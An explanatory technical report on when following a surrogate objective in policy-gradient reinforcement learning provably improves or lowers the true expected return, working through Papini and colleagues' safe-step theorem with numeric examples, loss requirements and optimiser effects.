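# Safe updates along a surrogate objective: when maximising a proxy improves the true expected return, and when it cannot

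## The true return, the surrogate and the update

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its designers choose a reward that expresses what they want, so the true objective is the total reward the system can expect to collect. Training often increases a different quantity, called a surrogate objective, which can raise or lower the true objective. Whether a designer can bound the loss from a single update in advance depends on the slope of the true objective along the direction of the update and on how sharply that objective can curve.

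### Policies and returns

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat meant to hold a room at 70°F. At each moment, it measures the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One policy is to turn the heater on whenever the temperature is below 70°F, but a lower threshold would be better if the room keeps warming for a while after the heater stops.

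We improve a policy in small steps by adjusting a list of numbers, its parameters θ. The thermostat's θ might hold the temperature at which the heater is equally likely to be on or off, and a second number that sets how sharply that probability changes with temperature. For a language model, θ is the network's weights, often billions of them, and an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) is usually a single prompt with a single completion. *Balancing Learning Speed and Stability in Policy Gradient via Adaptive Exploration* (Papini, Battistello and Restelli, 2020) studies controllers of the kind a robot might use. They draw each action from a bell curve whose centre depends on the current state and whose width sets how much the controller experiments.

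The same policy earns different totals in different episodes, because the policy and the environment both involve chance. The return is the average over all the episodes that could occur:

J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ]

Here τ is an episode produced by the policy with parameters θ, R(τ) is its total reward (often with later rewards counting for less), and E denotes the average. Many authors use "return" for the total reward of one episode and call J the expected return. The true return is J under the reward the designers care about.

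### The policy gradient

The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the vector of J's slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which J increases fastest, and its length ‖∇J‖ is the slope in that direction. Gradient ascent repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient, replacing θ with θ + η∇J, where η is the step size.

Outside toy problems nobody can compute ∇J exactly, since it depends on every episode that might happen. Policy gradient methods estimate it from episodes that did happen. The derivation, as Lambert sets it out, starts from J as a sum over episodes of probability times reward. Only the probabilities depend on θ. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, which turns the gradient back into an average over episodes. The log-probability of an episode then splits into a part for the starting state, a part for the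 environment's responses and a part for the policy's own choices. Neither the starting state's probability nor the environment's responses involve θ, so their derivatives vanish and only the policy's choices remain:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy picks action aₜ in state sₜ. This is a very convenient formula, because it requires no model of the environment. The system runs N episodes, works out the bracket for each one, and averages. The resulting algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

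*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the update as raising the log-probability of actions that led to high returns and lowering that of actions that led to low ones. If every reward is positive, however, the update pushes every sampled action up, and the good ones up more. Most implementations therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that each term is multiplied by the advantage, which is how much better an action did than the policy's average. A baseline that does not depend on the action makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average.

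Noise in the gradient estimate is a serious problem. For example, a policy with one parameter θ might pick action A with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and action B otherwise, where A earns 1 and B earns 0. At θ = 0 the two actions are equally likely and the true gradient is 0.25. The estimate from a single episode is 0.5 if the policy picked A and 0 if it picked B, so it averages 0.25 but never equals 0.25 in any one episode. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the raw estimator is unbiased, but any one finite batch can differ from the true gradient. Lambert adds that the noise is worse where rewards are sparse. Papini and colleagues use a refinement called GPOMDP, which credits each reward only to the actions that came before it.

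### Why anyone follows something else

A surrogate S(θ) is any differentiable objective that training follows in place of J. There are three quite different reasons to want one.

One is that steepest ascent on J can be short-sighted. The bell-curve controllers show this well. Random actions cost reward now, so the gradient of J tends to shrink the width of the curve, and the system stops experimenting before it has learned much. Papini and colleagues saw this on Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. Ordinary gradient ascent always ended up reducing the width, and the instability that came with this forced them to cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.01. Their remedy was to choose the width by a more far-sighted objective, which approximates the return one update into the future:

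S = J + α σ² ‖∇ᵤJ‖

Here σ is the width, α is a fixed constant, and ∇ᵤJ is the gradient with respect to the parameters that set the centre of the curve. The added term favours widths from which the next update can increase J a lot. (The paper calls this surrogate L, but it also uses L for the smoothness constant below, so this report uses S.) With this surrogate, the system settled on an intermediate width whether it started from 5 or 0.5, learned faster and reached optimal performance. Its return also oscillated noticeably, which the paper attributes partly to noise in the estimated gradient of S. The second half of the paper is an attempt to keep such oscillations within a limit.

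Exploration bonuses and auxiliary losses are both meant to help the system learn. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, added a novelty bonus to the reward of language models learning to solve maths problems. The answers became more varied, but accuracy in maths dropped slightly and performance on general knowledge got worse. They concluded that the bonus belongs in a separate explorer model, whose correct solutions are then used to train a student that never receives the bonus. *CDE* (2025) keeps a single model and caps a curiosity bonus at a fraction of the original reward, on the grounds that simply adding it can be unstable. An auxiliary loss trains the network on an extra task alongside the main one. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, observe that such tasks help to build useful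 internal representations, but that it is hard to know when they start to hurt the main task.

Another reason to use a surrogate is that fresh episodes take a lot of time or computation to collect. Designers therefore like to take several updates from one batch, but after the first update the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy. Weighting each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one can correct for this. For a language model, the ratio for a whole response is a product over every token (a word or piece of a word) in it, and Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, judge its range and variance too large for direct use. They maximise a surrogate that adds up the ratios of the individual tokens, and show that it approximates the true objective to first order while the old and new policies stay close. *Trust Region Masking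 for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that, for a surrogate of this type, the gradient equals the true gradient at the policy that produced the data. The first update therefore starts in the right direction, and errors arise as the policy moves away from the one that produced the data.

Finally, the true reward may be impossible to measure. No program can score how much an answer helped the person who asked. According to Lambert, training from human feedback exists because nobody has a universally good reward function for chatbots. Developers train a reward model on human judgements and maximise its score, which is at best correlated with how well the chatbot does in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) says more generally that learning uses a proxy reward, inferred from people's preferences or written by hand, because the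 true one is unavailable.

This last case is harder than the others. With an exploration bonus or old data, the batch still contains the true reward, so the same episodes can be used to estimate ∇J. With a reward model, the batch contains only the model's scores, so the policy gradient formula estimates ∇S. Estimating ∇J then requires separate information about what people actually wanted.

### The slope of the true return along the update

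An update has the form θ_new = θ + ηx, where x is the update direction and η is the step size. Following the surrogate S means taking x = ∇S with η > 0. The update then moves θ a distance s = η‖x‖.

The answer comes from the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It also has a geometric meaning:

⟨a, b⟩ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … = ‖a‖ ‖b‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between a and b. It is positive when the angle is acute, zero when it is a right angle and negative when it is obtuse. Dividing the inner product of ∇J and x by the length of x gives the scalar projection of ∇J onto x:

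λ = ⟨∇J, x⟩ / ‖x‖ = ‖∇J‖ cos φ

This λ is the rate at which the true return changes with distance moved along x. A very short move changes J by about λ times s.

Suppose there are two parameters, with ∇J = (3, 4) and ∇S = (8, 6). The true gradient has length 5 and the surrogate's has length 10. Their inner product is 3 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 48, so λ = 48/10 = 4.8, and the angle between them is about 16 degrees. A move of length 0.1 along ∇S raises J by roughly 0.48, nearly as much as the 0.5 from a move of the same length along ∇J. If the surrogate's gradient is instead (8, −6), the inner product is 24 − 24 = 0, and a short move along ∇S leaves J almost unchanged. If it is (6, −8), the inner product is −14 and λ is −1.4, so a short move along ∇S lowers J.

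λ projects the true gradient onto the direction of movement, and is easily confused with the projection of ∇S onto ∇J. In the first example, that second projection is 48/5 = 9.6, which is the rate at which the *surrogate* rises when moving along ∇J. Multiplying S by 100 raises it to 960 but leaves λ at 4.8, because rescaling the surrogate does not change the direction of its gradient. The two projections always have the same sign, because each is the same inner product divided by a positive length. Either one therefore shows whether the surrogate and the true return conflict, but only λ measures how much J stands to lose.

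Du and colleagues work with the cosine of the angle, which is λ without the factor ‖∇J‖. *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019), a later paper on auxiliary tasks, interprets a cosine of −1 as the auxiliary task working against the main one, 0 as it having no impact, and 1 as it teaching the same features and so adding no useful information. The interpretation of 0 holds only for very short steps, because J can curve downwards even when its initial slope along the step is zero. A cosine of 1 may mean the auxiliary task is redundant, but it is the best case for avoiding a fall in J. Unlike λ, the cosine does not reflect the size of the true gradient, which shrinks towards zero near a peak of J. Even a perfectly aligned surrogate then offers very little gain per unit of distance, so a modest step can overshoot the peak.

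### Smoothness, and the question

λ describes the slope at the starting point only. To say anything about a step of real length, one needs a limit on how quickly the slope can change, and smoothness is that limit. In words, J is smooth with constant L if its gradient never changes by more than L per unit of distance moved. As a formula, for any two settings θ and θ′ of the parameters:

‖∇J(θ′) − ∇J(θ)‖ ≤ L ‖θ′ − θ‖

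A small L means that the slope of J changes slowly, while a large L allows it to change sharply. In the example with λ = 4.8, suppose that L = 2. The slope of J along ∇S can then fall by at most 2 for each unit of distance, so J must keep rising for at least 2.4 units. Beyond that, J may rise or fall. L does not depend on S. The surrogate can be arbitrarily jagged away from the current θ, because the guarantee concerns the true return and the update uses only the surrogate's gradient at θ.

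Papini and colleagues call an update safe if J(θ_new) − J(θ) ≥ C, where C is a requirement fixed by the designer. With C = −10, for instance, the expected return may drop by up to 10. This definition covers only expected return, so it protects against other harms only to the extent that the reward accounts for them. Their Theorem 4.3 gives a formula, in terms of λ, L and C, for the largest step along the surrogate's gradient ∇S that the smoothness bound can guarantee to be safe.

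## Setting the permitted loss and computing the largest safe step

Theorem 4.3 takes the requirement C as an input, so the designer has to choose C before computing a step. A looser C allows longer steps, which let the system learn faster but risk larger drops in true return along the way.

### Choosing the requirement

The best-known choice is C = 0, or monotonic improvement, under which no update may lower the true return. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019) adopts it for systems that have to learn on real equipment. Every intermediate policy runs on that equipment, whereas in a simulator only the final policy matters. With most reinforcement learning algorithms, the return goes up and down during training. If the first policy has an acceptable return and C = 0 holds at every update, every later policy has an acceptable return too. The drawback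 is slow convergence, which the paper reports even on small problems.

A second option is to permit a fixed loss at each update, such as C = −10. This makes sense when a temporary drop might pay for itself later, as with the exploration objectives described above. Papini (2020), in *Safe Policy Optimization*, a doctoral dissertation, calls the permitted loss an exploration budget, meaning the immediate return that the designer is willing to spend on exploring. (The dissertation writes the budget as a positive number, so some signs in its formulas are the opposite of those in Theorem 4.3.)

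The trouble with a fixed loss is that it applies to each update separately. If every one of T updates satisfies J(new) − J(old) ≥ C, then adding up the T inequalities gives

J(after T updates) − J(start) ≥ T × C

With C = −10, fifty updates could lower the return by 500 without ever breaking the requirement. This happens only if every update loses the full amount, which is much more likely when the surrogate rewards something that the true return penalises, because the updates then all push the true return down. A designer who can tolerate a total loss of B over T updates can set C = −B/T, but when T is large this is close to requiring monotonic improvement.

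A third option is to put a floor under the return. To keep it from ever falling below that of the starting policy, the designer sets

C = J(start) − J(now)

and recomputes C before each update. Suppose the starting policy earns 100 and the current one earns 400. Then C = −300, so the next update may lose up to 300. If it loses 200, C becomes −100 for the update after that. Losses therefore cannot accumulate past the floor, however long the run. Papini and colleagues suggest this choice for safety-critical systems whose initial policy was designed to be safe. It also suits a designer who wants to replace a reliable existing controller with one that learns, and who starts the learner as a copy of the old controller.

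The floor permits no loss at the first update, when C = 0, and it allows a single update to undo everything the system has learned. The designer must also know J(now), which in practice means estimating it from a finite number of episodes. Setting C to a fixed loss requires no such estimate.

The 2019 paper by Papini and colleagues proposes a floor that rises as the system improves. Under this "milestone constraint", the return may never fall below a fixed fraction of the best return so far. With a fraction of 90% and a best return of 400, the floor is 360. This only works if returns are positive, since a best return of −100 would put the floor at −90, above the best return. Another way to stop one update from using up the whole permitted loss is to impose a fixed loss limit and a floor together, using the larger of their two values of C. If the floor is the initial policy's return of 100,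 the current policy earns 104 and the fixed limit is 10, the two values are −4 and −10, so C = −4.

### What the expected return leaves out

All of these requirements concern an average over episodes. C therefore does not distinguish a policy that earns 900 in every episode from one that averages 900 by earning 1,000 in nine episodes out of ten and nothing in the tenth.

This matters most for rare disasters. Suppose an update makes a robot slightly faster, which adds 1 to the reward of each episode, but also gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance per episode of breaking its arm. If the reward function subtracts 500 for a broken arm, the average penalty is 0.5 per episode. The expected return goes up by 0.5 and the update satisfies monotonic improvement, even though the owner can now expect to replace an arm every thousand episodes. If the reward function subtracts 5,000, the average penalty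 is 5 and the update fails the test. If it subtracts nothing, because nobody thought of broken arms, the expected return rises by 1 and no choice of C would account for the broken arms.

Papini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their 2019 paper assumes that the reward encodes all possible damage, and their 2020 paper applies the same condition to the idea of a safe starting policy. Papini adds that it can be hard to express safety as an expected return, because an event may be intolerable however rare it is, and because summing rewards lets a large gain offset a large loss.

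One alternative the dissertation reviews replaces the average with an objective that gives more weight to bad outcomes, such as the conditional value at risk, which is the average over only the worst few per cent of episodes. Another keeps the reward unchanged and limits separate quantities, such as a robot's power consumption. Either could be better than a strict C when the main worry is a rare accident.

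### From smoothness to the longest safe step

After choosing C, the designer finds how far the parameters can move along the update direction x before the guarantee no longer holds. The derivation requires only the scalar projection λ and the smoothness constant L.

Let u = x/‖x‖ be the vector of length 1 that points along x. After a move of length s, the parameters are θ + su, and the slope of J in the direction of travel is ⟨∇J(θ + su), u⟩. At s = 0 this slope is λ. By smoothness, the gradient changes by at most Ls over a distance s. The slope is the component of the gradient along a vector of length 1, so it cannot have changed by more than the gradient itself:

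slope at distance s ≥ λ − Ls

The total change in J is the area under the slope between 0 and s. The area under the straight line λ − Ls is λs − Ls²/2, and therefore

J(new) − J(old) ≥ λs − Ls²/2

J would gain λs if its slope stayed at λ for the whole step. Curvature can reduce this gain by at most Ls²/2. For short steps λs is the larger term, because halving s halves λs but divides Ls²/2 by four. Papini and colleagues (2019) prove this inequality for any change to the parameters, as long as the new values stay within the permitted set and that set contains the straight line between any two of its points.

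As a function of s, the right-hand side is a parabola that opens downwards. It peaks where λ − Ls = 0, at a step of λ/L, and its height there is

C* = λ²/(2L)

So C* is the largest gain that the bound can guarantee for a step along x. A step might still meet a requirement above C*, but this argument cannot prove that it will.

For any C up to C*, the safe steps are those that satisfy

λs − Ls²/2 ≥ C

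or, after multiplying by 2 and moving everything to one side,

Ls² − 2λs + 2C ≤ 0

This is an ordinary quadratic inequality. It holds between the two roots

s = (λ ± √(λ² − 2LC)) / L

and the longest safe step is the larger root. To put it in the form of Theorem 4.3, note that 2L = λ²/C*, so λ² − 2LC equals λ²(1 − C/C*). Its square root is |λ|√(1 − C/C*). Writing λ as |λ| times its sign then gives

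s = (|λ|/L) × (sign λ + √(1 − C/C*))

where sign λ is 1 if λ is positive and −1 if it is negative. Papini and colleagues state the theorem in terms of the step size η, which is s divided by the length of x. The formula assumes that λ is not zero, since C* would then be zero and the fraction C/C* would have no meaning.

When λ is positive and C = 0, the square root equals 1 and the formula reduces to s = 2λ/L, twice the distance at which the guaranteed gain peaks. In the earlier example with ∇J = (3, 4), ∇S = (8, 6) and L = 2, the bound peaks at a distance of 2.4, with a guaranteed gain of C* = 5.76. Beyond that distance J might start to fall, but it would take at least another 2.4 units to lose what it had gained, so the longest monotonic step is 4.8. Since ∇S has length 10, this corresponds to η = 0.48.

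Following a surrogate instead of the true gradient reduces the best guaranteed gain. In the same example, a step along ∇J itself has λ = ‖∇J‖ = 5, which gives C* = 6.25. In general λ = ‖∇J‖ cos φ, so the best guaranteed gain along the surrogate is cos²φ times the best guaranteed gain along the true gradient. This factor is about 92% in the example, where φ is 16 degrees, and falls to 25% at 60 degrees.

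The derivation does not use the fact that x is the gradient of S. The formula requires only the projection of ∇J onto x. Papini notes in a footnote that the result holds for any update direction, even one that is not the gradient of any function. The direction could be an average of past gradients, a gradient with its largest entries clipped, or a direction picked at random.

The argument also applies when J is not a reward. A designer with a separate cost, such as power consumption, could apply it to the expected cost with the sign reversed, provided that the expected cost is smooth too. If neither requirement includes a gain, so that making no update would satisfy both, then the shorter of the two longest steps also satisfies both.

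The "largest" safe step in the theorem is the longest step that the bound can prove safe, with L as a worst case. If J curves less than L allows, or curves upwards, much longer steps may also be safe. The formula cannot identify them because it depends on J only through λ and L.

### How much a permitted loss buys

Take λ = 0.5 and L = 10. Then C* = 0.25/20 = 0.0125, and the step with the best guarantee is λ/L = 0.05. The longest safe step depends on C as follows:

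| Requirement C | Longest step s |
|---|---|
| 0.0125 (equal to C*) | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.072 |
| 0 | 0.1 |
| −0.01 | 0.117 |
| −0.1 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 0.5 |

A positive requirement C also rules out steps that are too short to guarantee the required gain. To guarantee a gain of 0.01, the step must be between 0.028 and 0.072. When C is zero or negative and λ is positive, every step from zero up to the maximum is safe.

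Permitting a loss lengthens the step surprisingly little. A permitted loss of 0.01, which is nearly as large as the best guaranteed gain, makes the step only 17% longer than under monotonic improvement. To make the step five times as long, the designer has to permit a loss of 1, or 80 times the best guaranteed gain. This is because the curvature penalty grows with the square of the distance. Once the permitted loss is much larger than C*, the step grows roughly with its square root, so doubling the step requires permitting about four times the loss.

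Papini and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments. They built an algorithm that always takes the longest safe step, and first tested it on a simple control task, comparing C = 0 with a floor at the starting policy's return. Learning was faster with the floor and reached optimal performance in a reasonable time. On Cart-Pole, where their far-sighted exploration objective had made the return oscillate, they permitted a fixed loss of 10, 100 or 1,000 per update. The oscillations became smaller, but only the run with a permitted loss of 1,000 reached optimal performance in a reasonable time, even though the Cart-Pole runs ignored sampling error in the gradients. Accounting for that error would have shortened the steps further.

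The best possible return on that task is 1,000, and a policy that drops the pole at once earns close to nothing, so no update could lose more than about 1,000. Setting C = −1,000 therefore puts no meaningful limit on the loss. It was useful only because it lengthened the steps that the formula produced, which were still short enough to damp the oscillations. Papini acknowledges this, and suggests that one could tune the permitted loss like any other setting once it has lost its precise meaning. That may well be a sensible way to train a controller, but it gives the designer no useful guarantee about how much return an update can lose.

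Papini and colleagues (2019) report a similar result for the milestone constraint, on a version of Cart-Pole with two possible actions. Looser constraints made learning faster, but the return did not oscillate noticeably in any run, including a comparison run that used the same step size with no guarantee. They conclude that their settings were still too cautious. The likely cause is L, which they calculate from worst-case assumptions. When L is far too large, C* and the permitted steps are far too small. They say that C* is too small to matter in practice, so they are more interested in requirements of zero or below.

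With C = 0, the longest safe step guarantees only that J will not fall, whereas a step half as long guarantees the full gain C*. The 2020 paper takes the longest step in the hope of converging faster, because the change in J is usually better than the worst case. The 2019 paper tested this choice on a one-dimensional control task, comparing the step that maximised the guaranteed gain per episode with one twice as long. (Both steps were half the length of their counterparts here, to allow for sampling error.) The longer step reached a good policy sooner, but the shorter one achieved a higher return in the long run.

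### Two parabolas

An example from Du and colleagues makes it possible to check the formula exactly. They use it to motivate a rule for ignoring an auxiliary task when its gradient disagrees with that of the main task. There is a single parameter θ, a main loss (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss θ². Putting a minus sign in front of each turns them into objectives to maximise:

J(θ) = −(θ − 10)²

S(θ) = −θ²

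The true return peaks at θ = 10 and the surrogate peaks at θ = 0. The gradients are ∇J = −2(θ − 10) and ∇S = −2θ. The slope of J falls by exactly 2 for every unit increase in θ, so L = 2 and the bound holds with equality.

At θ = −20, ∇J = 60 and ∇S = 40, so both objectives improve as θ increases. With only one parameter, gradients of the same sign point in the same direction, so λ is the full slope of the true return, 60. The formula gives C* = 60²/4 = 900, at a step of 60/2 = 30. That step reaches θ = 10, the peak of J, and raises the true return from −900 to 0, a gain that matches the bound exactly.

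With C = 0, the longest safe step is 60, which lands on θ = 40. There J = −(30)² = −900, the same as at the start, because the update has crossed the peak and stopped at the same height on the other side. Any longer step would take J below its starting value and violate the requirement.

Always taking the longest safe step can prevent any improvement. At θ = 40 both gradients are negative, and λ is again 60 because the true return now rises at that rate as θ decreases. The formula therefore permits another step of 60, which returns θ to −20. The system could alternate between −20 and 40 forever, satisfying the monotonic improvement condition at every update without ever increasing the return. This happens because J curves by the full amount L everywhere. In most problems L is an overestimate, and the longest safe step will end well before the return falls back to its starting value.

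The jump to 40 lowers the surrogate S from −400 to −1,600. From −20, only steps shorter than 40 raise S, so a designer who wants both objectives to rise has to choose one of those, even though the theorem permits a step of 60.

Suppose instead that the system follows S in small steps, with η = 0.1. Each update then multiplies θ by 0.8, taking it from −20 to −16, then to −12.8, and so on towards 0. Every update raises the true return J. After ten updates, θ is about −2.1 and J is about −148. But J never exceeds −100, its value at θ = 0, because the gradient of S is zero there and the updates stop. J still has a slope of 20 there, and moving on to θ = 10 would raise it by another 100. A run can therefore consist entirely of safe updates and still end at the wrong policy.

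The two objectives conflict only between their peaks. At θ = 5, ∇J = 10 and ∇S = −10, so λ = −10. Following the surrogate from there lowers the true return from −25 to −36 at θ = 4, and to −100 at θ = 0. The perfect agreement at −20 does not rule out this conflict because, as Du and colleagues point out, the similarity between two gradients is local. λ must therefore be recomputed at every update.

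## What a negative projection rules out

In the example with two parabolas, following the surrogate from θ = 5 lowered the true return, and λ was −10. Theorem 4.3 still gives a largest safe step when λ is negative. Depending on the requirement C, that step is backwards, forwards or zero.

### The formula with λ below zero

With sign λ = −1, the formula becomes

s = (|λ|/L) × (√(1 − C/C*) − 1)

The square root is below 1 when C is positive, 1 when C is zero and above 1 when C is negative, so s has the opposite sign to C. If λ = −0.5 and L = 10, which are the values from the earlier table with the sign of λ reversed, C* is still 0.0125.

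If the designer requires a gain of 0.01, the square root is about 0.447 and s is about −0.028. A negative s means moving against the surrogate, which lowers S at first and raises J. Any backward move of between 0.028 and 0.072 guarantees the gain. The formula gives the shortest of these moves, because −0.028 is the largest value of s in the range.

With C = 0, the bound cannot guarantee that any forward step is safe, so the largest safe step is zero. Backward steps of up to 0.1 are also safe. With C = −0.01, forward steps of up to about 0.017 are safe, whereas the same permitted loss allowed a step of 0.117 when λ was +0.5.

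When λ is negative, the largest safe step is negative only if C is above zero, though Papini and colleagues comment below their theorem that it is negative for every negative λ. Papini's dissertation covers the other two cases. If C is zero (monotonic improvement), the only safe step is zero, and if C is below zero (a permitted loss), a small enough step along the surrogate is always safe.

The 2020 paper also describes the negative step as following ∇J instead. This is accurate for the paper's own algorithm, which applies the theorem to the single parameter that sets the width of the bell curve. A single parameter can move in only two directions, so moving against ∇S is the same as moving along ∇J. With more parameters, the reversed surrogate can be a poor substitute. If ∇J = (3, 4) and ∇S = (6, −8), reversing ∇S gives (−6, 8), which is 74 degrees away from ∇J. The true return rises by 1.4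 per unit of distance in that direction and by 5 along ∇J, so a designer who needs a gain does better to follow ∇J.

### Short steps are certain to lose

This shows only that the bound cannot guarantee that a forward step is safe under C = 0. Such a step might still be harmless, just as many steps longer than 2λ/L are harmless when λ is positive. But we can show that short forward steps do harm.

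The derivation of the theorem used smoothness to limit how fast the slope of J can fall. Smoothness equally limits how fast the slope can rise. After a move of length s along the update direction,

slope at distance s ≤ λ + Ls

The area under this line bounds the change in J from above. Since λ = −|λ|,

J(new) − J(old) ≤ −|λ|s + Ls²/2 = −s(|λ| − Ls/2)

The bracket is positive whenever s is below 2|λ|/L. Every positive step shorter than 2|λ|/L therefore lowers the true return, whatever J looks like further away. (Papini proves the two-sided version of the smoothness bound in an appendix, although the theorem itself needs only the lower side.)

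In the example, 2|λ|/L is 0.1, so any forward step shorter than 0.1 lowers J. The guaranteed loss is greatest at a step of 0.05, where J must fall by at least 0.0125 and, by the lower bound, at most 0.0375.

When λ is positive, the permitted loss is a worst case, and an update that takes the longest safe step will often increase J. When λ is negative, a short step must reduce J. For C = −0.01, the longest safe step is 0.017, and the upper bound shows that this step reduces J by at least 0.0071, or 71% of the permitted loss. If λ stays at −0.5 for a hundred such updates, the return falls by at least 0.71, even though every update meets the requirement.

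The upper bound also identifies steps that are certain to break the requirement. With C = −0.01, any forward step between 0.028 and 0.072 loses more than the permitted 0.01. For steps between 0.017 and 0.028, or beyond 0.072, λ and L are not enough to determine whether the requirement is met.

Overestimating L shortens the range of steps that a designer can prove harmful, just as it shortens the range they can prove safe. If the true constant in this example were 2 instead of 10, every step up to 0.5 would lower the return, but a designer using L = 10 could prove this only for steps up to 0.1.

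### Longer steps may end higher

For steps longer than 2|λ|/L, the return may be higher than at the start. Suppose J = cos θ, the current parameter is θ = 1, and the surrogate update increases θ. The slope of J at θ = 1 is λ = −sin 1, or about −0.84. The slope of a cosine never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance, so L = 1. The return is therefore certain to be lower than at the start for any step shorter than s = 2 × 0.84, or about 1.68.

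The actual loss lasts much longer. J starts at 0.54 and falls to −1 at θ = π, a distance of 2.14 from the start. It then climbs back to its starting value at s = 2π − 2, or about 4.28. The update produces a gain just beyond that point, and J peaks at 1 when s is about 5.28.

A designer who knew only λ and L would have no grounds for taking that step. A straight line with a slope of −0.84 has the same λ and also satisfies L = 1, but it never turns upwards. The true return in the example with two parabolas never turns upwards either. There λ = −10 and L = 2 at θ = 5, so a loss is certain up to a distance of 10, and J keeps falling forever beyond that. The same is true of any J that only curves downwards along the line of travel, since such a function stays below its initial tangent.

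To justify a longer step, the designer needs information from further away, such as a test of the new policy in a simulator. It would be risky to assume that a return that falls at first will end up higher further out. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) measured the returns of partly trained policies on standard control tasks and Atari games, at increasing distances along the policy gradient, the direction with the best possible λ. In almost every task, they occasionally found "cliffs", where the return held steady or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. On one task, balancing a double pendulum, the return fell much faster along the gradient than against it. The initial slope had the right sign but did not show which direction was better further out.

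They also tested whether the cliffs affect training. They trained 12 saved policies that faced a cliff and 12 that did not for a few steps each with A2C, a common policy gradient algorithm. In one setting, the return fell by an average of 7.0% for the policies facing a cliff and rose by 4.4% for the others. They varied the settings to make sure the updates went far enough to reach the cliffs, so the experiment shows that cliffs can do damage, but not how often they do.

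### When λ is zero

Theorem 4.3 excludes λ = 0, but the two bounds still apply. They reduce to

−Ls²/2 ≤ J(new) − J(old) ≤ Ls²/2

The lower bound is negative for every step of positive length, so no gain is guaranteed and any such step may reduce the true expected return. Under C = 0, the bound again allows only a step of length zero. The reason not to take a step is weaker here than when λ is negative, because the upper bound is positive and a short step may well improve the return.

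In the cosine example, λ and L are identical at θ = 0 and θ = π, and the slope is zero at both points. J is at a peak at θ = 0, so every short step lowers the return, but it is at its lowest point at θ = π, so every short step from there raises the return.

With a permitted loss, the longest safe step is √(2|C|/L), a result that Papini gives separately. The table compares it with the steps for λ = 0.5 and λ = −0.5, again with L = 10:

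| Requirement C | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 | λ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.072 | none | −0.028 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 0.117 | 0.045 | 0.017 |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.141 | 0.1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.4 |

Changing λ from positive to negative always shortens the longest safe step by 2|λ|/L, which is 0.1 here. That is a large difference under a strict requirement, but with a permitted loss of 1 it shortens the step by only a fifth, so the system follows a conflicting surrogate almost as fast as a helpful one. Loosening C to speed up learning therefore also removes most of the protection against conflict.

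λ can be zero because ∇J itself is zero, as at the top of a peak, or because the two gradients are at right angles. In a model with very many parameters, the second case is the natural result when the surrogate has nothing to do with the true return. Two random directions in such a space are very likely to be almost perpendicular, as Sullivan and colleagues note about the random directions in their own plots. An irrelevant surrogate is thus more likely to give a λ close to zero than a strongly negative one, and curvature then decides whether the return rises or falls.

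### The optimiser can change the sign

Most training programs pass ∇S to an optimiser, which averages it with earlier gradients or rescales its entries, so the resulting update is not a multiple of ∇S. The theorem holds for any update direction, so x should be the change that the optimiser actually makes. The λ of this update can have a different sign from the λ of ∇S.

If ∇J = (3, 4) and ∇S = (8, −5), their inner product is 24 − 20 = 4, so following ∇S directly gives λ = 0.42 and a short step raises the true return. The result changes if the system uses Adam, a common optimiser. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first update, this leaves little more than the sign of each gradient entry, so the update direction is (1, −1). Its inner product with ∇J is 3 − 4 = −1, and λ is −0.71.

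The update still raises the surrogate, but it lowers the true return. The gradients of the two objectives have the same sign in the first parameter and opposite signs in the second. The first entry of ∇S is larger in size, so following ∇S directly still raised J. Adam made the two entries equal in size, and J falls because it is more sensitive to the second parameter. Rescaling can also help. If the surrogate's gradient is (−8, 5), following it directly lowers J, but Adam's first update raises it.

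Rescaling cannot always make a negative λ positive. If ∇J and ∇S have opposite signs in every entry, multiplying each entry by a positive number leaves λ negative. With a single parameter, rescaling can never change the sign of λ.

The natural gradient also rescales the gradient, measuring distance by how much the policy's behaviour changes. For a controller that draws its actions from a bell curve, Papini and colleagues point out that it multiplies the gradient for the centre by σ², the square of the width. If the other parameter is the logarithm of the width, the natural gradient also halves that entry. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is (8, −5) and the true return's gradient is (3, 4), with the entry for the centre listed first. With σ = 1, the surrogate's gradient becomes (8, −2.5), and its inner product with (3, 4) is 14. With σ = 0.5, it becomes (2, −2.5), and the inner product is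 −4. The same pair of gradients can therefore give a safe direction when the controller's actions vary widely and an unsafe one when they vary less.

Momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running average of past gradients, can make λ negative even when there is no surrogate. Take J = −(θ − 10)² and suppose θ has just overshot the peak and is at 11, where the gradient is −2. If the running average was 10 during the climb and the new gradient gets a weight of 0.1, the average is now 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8, so the update keeps moving θ to the right, away from the peak. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cautious Optimizers*, note that for this reason momentum methods can increase the loss they are trying to minimise, even with infinitesimally small steps. In their idealised continuous-time analysis, the sum of the loss and a term resembling kinetic energy steadily decreases, but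 the loss itself can rise for a while as long as the other term falls by more.

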